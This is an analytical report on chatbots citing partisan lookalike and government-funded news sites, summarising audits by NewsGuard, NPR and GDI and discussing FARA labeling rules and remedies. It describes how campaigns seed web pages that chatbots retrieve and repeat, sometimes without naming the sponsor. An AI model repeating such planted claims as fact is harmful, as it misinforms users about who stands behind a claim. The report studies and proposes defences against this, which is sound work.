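NewsGuard tested seven chatbots for an article that Politico published on 25 September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the questions involved twelve partisan websites that resemble local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of the 168 answers. In 7.7% of answers, such a site was the only source named in the text. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

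The percentages for each chatbot fit 24 answers apiece, which makes them easier to compare with the earlier tests of the Clock Tower sites.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan lookalike, out of 24 | Seen citing a Clock Tower site when the question did not name it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | No |
| Copilot | 13 | Yes |
| Perplexity | 13 | Yes |
| Claude | 12 | No |
| Gemini | 10 | No |
| Meta AI | 9 | No published test |
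| Grok | 7 | No published test |

NewsGuard's results are evidence against one possible explanation of Drop Site's results, that Perplexity and Copilot check their sources less carefully than other chatbots. Claude was within one answer of Perplexity and Copilot in NewsGuard's results, and ChatGPT did worse than both. ChatGPT did not cite the Clock Tower sites in the spring, but this is weak reassurance because it evidently does cite obscure political sites when its search finds them.

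The 48.2% figure does not apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard appears to have chosen questions on which the twelve sites had relevant material, which would raise the number of citations. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. A repeat of the test by someone else would therefore be useful, although anyone can check whether an answer contains a link.

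Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period. If that explains the gap, a campaign could win citations just by publishing more, and Clock Tower X had published hundreds of articles by July. But the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how closely their articles matched the questions.

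The audit also gives some reason to doubt that an exposé will lead chatbots to warn their users. On 7 August the Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, identified the political organisations behind two of the Alaskan lookalikes. NewsGuard's audit, published seven weeks later, found only one warning in 168 answers. But some of those answers may predate the local report, and the Clock Tower story received far more attention. Still, a chatbot can only pass on a journalist's findings if it finds the article, and a question about a Senate candidate is unlikely to make it search for one.

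NPR tested ChatGPT on House races less than two weeks before the election. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes ten "local news" sites that each promote one Democrat. They belong to a network of 37 sites that VisionHeight, a digital security firm, identified. ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 responses, about half the total, according to *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). NPR could not establish who ran the sites.

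One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published only 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running in Michigan's 4th district. The site's source code labels the stories "news articles", which software can read but ordinary visitors don't see. When NPR asked which candidates in the district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first, said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Beacon. Google's products mostly avoided the network, according to Huo, so a site that does well in one company's search system may do badly in another's.

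McCann may have had the most detailed plan, and ChatGPT might have put him first even without the Beacon. But the case shows that a site may need little material to be cited.

The Ballot Brief provides better evidence that a chatbot's answer drew on a site's content. It credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake. Few other sources are likely to have made the same error, so Copilot probably got it from the Ballot Brief. Testers could use this method on the Clock Tower sites by finding a mistake or unusual claim that appears nowhere else and checking whether chatbots repeat it. The method doesn't require access to a company's search system, but it would miss answers that reflected only a site's general slant.

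The election tests also help explain how the Clock Tower sites could influence chatbots despite having few human visitors. Jacob Loukota, the founder of Smarter.Vote, another AI-built election site, told Duncan and Schaul that AI bots had cited it 1.7 million times, far more than the number of people who visited. The Ballot Brief's founder said Microsoft's AI systems had referred to his site more than 680,000 times in 30 days. Both figures come from the sites' owners, but if small publishers can get such counts, Clock Tower X may have them too. Those counts would be better evidence than anything its team has released.

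None of these election sites had to compete with as much reporting as exists on Gaza. Senate races are a somewhat closer comparison, because national news organisations follow them. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced which sources five models used when asked about the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok favored the New York Times and Claude relied on Wikipedia. This suggests that established sources displace small ones when they cover a subject well, though not always, since the NewsGuard audit's examples included lookalike sites covering Alaska's Senate race.

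### Tests with state propaganda

GDI's October study tested models on subjects with little coverage, such as Russia's supposed capture of Volnoye. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

Those figures include answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. GDI reports that Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers. These lower figures are a better guide to how often a user would be misinformed.

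In a small experiment in the same study, GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. It compared 34 answers produced without the list with 34 matching answers produced with it. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the answers without the list and only one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed, at 10 in one set and 13 in the other. Nobody has published a similar experiment for the Clock Tower sites.

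The sites appeared in most of the searches, but removing them made no measurable difference. One possible reason is that sites not on the list made the same claims. That could easily happen with Clock Tower articles, many of which make arguments that other supporters of Israel also make. But the experiment can't rule out an effect, because with only 34 pairs of answers it would probably not detect a change smaller than about 30 percentage points.

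Chatbots did much better in the August test by NPR and NewsGuard. The researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots in mid-July, for a total of 180 answers. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely than a page of ordinary search results to leave a false story unchallenged.

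The two studies conflict less than they appear to. GDI picked subjects that mainstream outlets had ignored, while NewsGuard had fact-checked every story in NPR's test, so a chatbot could find at least one reliable page on each. The studies also scored answers differently, so an answer that described a Russian claim and then rejected it could count as a repetition for GDI and a success for NPR. Wack, whose research NPR also cites, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which supports the first explanation.

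NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or the stories it got wrong may have had few other sources, which would explain both the citations and the failures.

Chatbots also seem to recognise famous state outlets more easily than unfamiliar ones. One of the false stories exaggerated the number of signatures on a petition against Taiwan's president. ChatGPT told the researchers that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked a similar question in Mandarin, Copilot repeated the false claim and cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. Allyvia and PaxPoint are also new and have no reputation, but their footers identify their sponsor, whereas AmigoNews posed as a news outlet.

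There is some evidence that a state can influence answers through training too. A study in Nature, described by NPR, found that models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The pattern held in other countries with little press freedom. The researchers think Beijing's control of the media has affected what models say in Chinese. But China influences most of what its news outlets publish in Chinese. Clock Tower X has about eleven websites, and they are in English, the language with the most other text for models to learn from.

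### How much applies to Gaza

For broad questions about the war, such as whether there was famine in Gaza, NPR's test is a better guide than GDI's because a chatbot can find plenty of reliable sources. The citation rates for questions about House races and Ukrainian villages would greatly overstate the sites' influence on answers to these broad questions.

The comparison with NPR's test is imperfect because the stories in that test were false, and a chatbot could correct them by finding a fact-check. Much of the Clock Tower material relies on emphasis and omission, as FactSignal's July article on control of Gaza does. A chatbot that is good at rejecting invented news may be worse at noticing that an accurate article has left out the strongest evidence against Israel. None of the later tests measured how well chatbots notice such omissions.

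The conditions for narrower questions about Gaza, such as those in the table, are closer to those in the election and GDI tests. The table's descriptions of competing sources are estimates, because no one has counted the pages available for each question.

| Question | Sources competing with a Clock Tower page | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Has Israel committed genocide in Gaza? | Thousands of pages from courts, governments, scholars and news outlets | NPR and NewsGuard |
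| Did Israeli forces kill Hind Rajab deliberately? | Several detailed investigations and some criticism of them | NPR and NewsGuard |
| Did a little-known journalist killed in Gaza belong to Hamas? | Perhaps a military statement, an employer's denial and a few local reports | GDI |
| Why did one aid convoy turn back on a particular day? | Perhaps statements from Israel and an aid agency | GDI |
| Is Wikipedia's article on the Gaza genocide biased? | Mostly complaints, since few people write articles to say that a page is fair | NPR's House races |

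The questions about the journalist and the convoy are the most worrying, because a chatbot's answer could depend on a handful of pages. FactSignal had already published the claim that most of Gaza's journalists had terrorist ties. If a user asked about one reporter and the chatbot found little else, it might apply that claim to the reporter without any evidence about them. A careful chatbot would say it had found no independent confirmation, as Claude did about Volnoye.

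Breaking news can briefly create the same conditions. In the first hours after a strike, the only sources may be an Israeli statement and a few local reports, even if large news organisations investigate later. The Clock Tower sites published articles within days of the start of the war with Iran, so their articles could appear before detailed investigations do. A test run a month after a strike would miss this, because the chatbot would have better sources by then.

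A question's wording can also narrow a widely covered subject, as the word "beneficial" may have done in Drop Site's question about military cooperation. Perplexity's citation of Allyvia is therefore more like ChatGPT's citation of the Kalamazoo Beacon than like a typical answer about Gaza. Each site existed to promote one side, and each question asked for the kind of material that side had published.

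Few people ask narrow questions, which also limits how many people a site can reach. Google objected that the questions in NPR's test were "rare" and did not represent normal use, and the same is true of most questions about a single convoy. Clock Tower X could try to compensate by covering hundreds of narrow subjects. To estimate how many users that reached, researchers would need data on how often people ask such questions, which AI companies do not publish.

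## Through 2026: disclosure law and how chatbot makers treat state-funded sites

US law requires Clock Tower X to tell readers that it distributes its articles on Israel's behalf, but does not require a chatbot to repeat that disclosure. If Perplexity summarises an Allyvia article and leaves out the sponsor, neither Perplexity nor Clock Tower X has clearly broken a rule.

### What the law requires

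FARA's labeling rule applies to "informational materials" that a registered foreign agent distributes in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Filing and labeling of political propaganda* (2023) requires these materials to carry "a conspicuous statement that the materials are distributed by the agent" for its foreign client and that the Justice Department has more information on file.

The labeling duty applies only to people and firms in the United States that must register as foreign agents. Perplexity is not working for Israel when its software finds a page in response to a user's question, so it does not have to label the page. That could change if a government asked a chatbot company to promote its pages. The Justice Department explained in the Federal Register (2025) that acting at a foreign client's "request" may be enough to make someone an agent. There is no sign of such a request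 here.

The rule also covers agents who cause material to be transmitted, so a prosecutor might instead try to hold Clock Tower X responsible for the chatbot's unlabeled answer. That argument would be weak because the firm labeled its page and neither wrote nor controls the chatbot's paraphrase.

It is less clear whether a label at the bottom of a web page is conspicuous enough. The current regulation, eCFR's *Administration and Enforcement of Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, as Amended* (2026), requires a label "at the beginning" of printed material, but material in other forms only has to be "accompanied by" one. The department last amended these regulations in 2007, and they have no provision specific to websites. The label's position matters for chatbots because text-extraction software often discards footers, so a label under the headline would have a better chance of reaching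 the model.

### The rule under consideration

The Justice Department proposed new labeling rules in January 2025. They would require a firm like Clock Tower X to put a label on a site's home page, its "about" page and every post. The label would have to stand out from the background and link to the firm's filings.

The proposal would also require the label next to the byline of any article that has one. Allyvia credits at least one article to "Allyvia", and if that counts as a byline, the sponsor's name would have to appear there. If it doesn't, a more visible footer might be enough, because the proposal does not make clear whether the label on an agent's own website must be at the top of the page.

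The proposed labeling provisions do not mention chatbots, but some of the department's reasoning applies to them. The department wanted broadcasters to repeat the label at the end of a program, and every hour during long ones, because people who tune in late miss the introduction. A chatbot user can similarly miss a label if the chatbot takes a passage from the middle of a page. Clock Tower X could avoid this by naming the sponsor in the body of its articles, but the proposal would not require that.

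Agents would add an image of the full label to social media posts too short to fit it as text. That would help human readers, but software that reads only text would miss the label.

The label would also have to name the country where the foreign client is located. In its June filing, Clock Tower X named its client as "HAVAS Media Network", and the Havas branch that hired it is in Frankfurt. If Havas counted as the client, a label naming Germany might satisfy the rule. The department's records describe the client as the State of Israel acting through Havas, so the department might reject that reading. The current footers name Israel, which is more informative than a label about a German advertising company would be.

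In August 2026 the Justice Department announced that it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all, of" the 2025 proposals. According to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026), the rule is expected to clarify the labeling of digital media, but the department gave no target date. The project had been in doubt, partly because former Attorney General Pam Bondi had made FARA enforcement a lower priority, according to *Final Rules (Finally)?* (2026) on FARA.us, a law firm's website about the act.

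On 16 September the department reminded the public that undisclosed foreign agents face civil and criminal penalties. The law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) describes this as a possible sign of more enforcement. The warning was about agents who hide their work, whereas Clock Tower X has registered.

Even a strict final rule would cover only what agents publish. Congress let the attorney general define a "conspicuous statement", but it put the duty to provide one on agents. The Justice Department probably could not extend that duty to chatbot makers without a new law.

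### What the companies said

Perplexity representative Beejoli Shah defended the company to Drop Site News by saying that users can follow its links and judge the originals for themselves, according to Correio do Brasil. The Justice Department, by contrast, proposed adding the client's country to the label to inform people who "do not follow up by viewing the information on the public record".

The defence also depends on chatbots linking to the right pages. In 2025 the Tow Center at Columbia University compared eight AI search engines and found them all bad at citing news, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Chatbots have changed a lot since then, so that result is a poor guide to their current accuracy. Even when a link is correct, users won't learn about a sponsor from it unless they open it.

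Anthropic told the Washington Examiner in March that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources and works to reduce them. This is more active than Perplexity's approach, but Anthropic did not mention any action against the Clock Tower sites. A quality review might also miss hidden government sponsorship if, for example, an Allyvia article had accurate figures and good references.

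OpenAI and Google did not comment to the Washington Examiner or the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft, whose Copilot chatbot cited the sites, does not appear to have commented on the campaign.

A company's failure to answer questions is a poor guide to how its chatbot behaves. In Drop Site's July test, ChatGPT and Gemini identified PaxPoint's sponsor, but Perplexity, whose maker answered questions, did not.

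The later election and propaganda tests showed that companies sometimes change specific answers after journalists contact them, but someone has to find those answers first. No company appears to have announced a new policy on state-funded sites in response to the July report.

### Where each remedy would act

Perplexity's answer about military cooperation shows where each remedy could apply. Perplexity has not explained how it produced that answer, so the table lists the usual steps of a chatbot search.

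| Step | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Clock Tower X publishes an article on Allyvia | A more prominent FARA label |
| Perplexity searches for relevant pages | An exclusion list |
| Perplexity decides which pages to favor | Ranking by reputation |
| The model writes "Yes" | An instruction to name government sponsors |
| The user sees a link to Allyvia | A sponsor label or reliability rating beside the link |

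An **exclusion list** would keep Allyvia out of the results, but Perplexity might still answer "Yes". In a small experiment by GDI, blocking sites made no clear difference to Claude's answers. GDI calls such a list a partial solution, and also considers it acceptable for a chatbot to cite a state-run site if the chatbot names the source and puts its claims in context.

Lists go out of date quickly, too. The Hanover Institute was cited within about a week of publishing its first reports, and a government can register another address if its site is blocked. Blocking would also hinder legitimate research, because Allyvia is a primary source for someone asking how Israel presents the alliance to Americans.

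**Ranking by reputation** would put Allyvia below established newspapers and research institutes. It is harder to evade than a list because a replacement site would also start with no reputation. But it would also push down a new, honest local newspaper, and Allyvia could still come first on a question that hardly anyone else has written about. A large state broadcaster would rank well because it has a big audience and many incoming links.

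**Naming the sponsor** deals most directly with the problem in Drop Site's example. A label such as "Allyvia, funded by the State of Israel" would keep the source available and let users judge it. The main difficulty is identifying the sponsor. The Justice Department's online system stores registration details in searchable fields, but Clock Tower X's June filing has Havas in the client field, mentions Israel only in its description of the work, and does not list the websites. A chatbot company would have to match sites to sponsors using site footers, news reports and the filed copies of articles. This would be a small job for the eleven known sites but much harder for every government's sites.

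A label beside a link would also do little for a user who reads only the chatbot's "Yes". The chatbot would do better to write that Allyvia, which Israel funds, argues that closer cooperation benefits the United States, and then give the main objections. Some readers might dismiss an accurate claim because of its sponsor, but they would at least know whose claim it was.

Reliability ratings can help users who do not recognise a site's name. NewsGuard's browser extension costs $4.95 a month, according to Novaknown, so it helps only people willing to pay. NewsGuard's May 2026 announcement covered ChatGPT and Gemini but not Perplexity, the chatbot in Drop Site's example.

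A chatbot maker that bought NewsGuard's ratings would be relying on one company's judgment. Some users would not trust that judgment, partly because NewsGuard also publishes the audits that make its ratings look necessary. Reliability and sponsorship are separate matters, so a rating would need to show both.

**Filtering training data** does not appear in the table because it happens long before anyone asks a question. A developer could exclude the Clock Tower sites by web address, as TildeOpen's developers did with sites under EU sanctions. This takes little work, but it would miss copies of the articles on other sites and would not stop a chatbot from retrieving Allyvia later. A developer could instead keep the articles and label each one with the sponsor's name, so that the model might learn to attribute the claims to Israel. Someone would need to test whether that works.

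For Allyvia, the most useful measures seem to be naming the sponsor in the chatbot's answer and giving less weight to unknown sites. Excluding the site would make more sense if it hid its sponsor or repeatedly published false claims.

### Applying the same rule to every government

Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* notes that other governments and companies also try to influence chatbots. A rule that singled out Israeli-funded sites would be unfair and would leave users exposed to sites funded by those other governments and companies.

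A rule for all state-funded sources would have to cover Qatar's Al Jazeera, Turkey's Anadolu Agency, the US-funded Voice of America and the BBC World Service, which receives British government money. These governments differ greatly in how much they control what the outlets publish. A label that only read "government-funded" would make the BBC World Service look much like Allyvia. A more useful label would also describe the government's control over the content, but chatbot makers would then have to settle bitter disputes about editorial independence.

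Labels would also need to cover the US military. Lawfare describes a group of Pentagon-linked sites that resemble news outlets. One of them, Kontur Novosti, publishes anti-Kremlin and pro-Ukraine coverage in Russian, and another, BlueShift News, publishes in English about space. The Pentagon does not have to register under FARA because it does not work for a foreign government. A chatbot that took its labels only from FARA filings would flag Allyvia but miss BlueShift News. It would also miss sites run from Moscow or Jerusalem by people with no agent in the United States.

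Relying on FARA alone could encourage secrecy. If chatbots blocked every site that appeared in the filings, governments would have a reason to use hidden firms instead of registered ones. Treating openly funded sites less strictly than disguised ones would reduce that incentive. By this standard, Allyvia should get a clear label, while a fake news site whose owner hides a government's role could be excluded.

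One question is how much government money a research institute can take before its reports need a label. Israel paid for the Hanover Institute's reports, so they clearly need one. The decision is harder for a university centre that gets a tenth of its budget from a foreign ministry. One reasonable approach would be to label a report if a government paid for it or had the power to approve it, and to list the institute's other government donors separately.

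The same rule should cover advertising. Misbar recounts reports that Google, which makes Gemini, has also sold advertising to the Israeli prime minister's office. If Google labeled Israeli-funded sources in Gemini's answers, it would be inconsistent to give that government's adverts a less visible disclosure. Google would also be deciding how to label a paying customer, which is a reason to publish the rule and let outsiders check how Google applies it.

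Some state-funded material may soon need no FARA label. The Justice Department has proposed exempting firms that only promote tourism, reasoning that readers can easily see which country is behind the promotion. Readers of a brochure or a tourist board's website probably can, but if a chatbot recommends a beach without naming the site behind the recommendation, the user may not know that a government paid for it.
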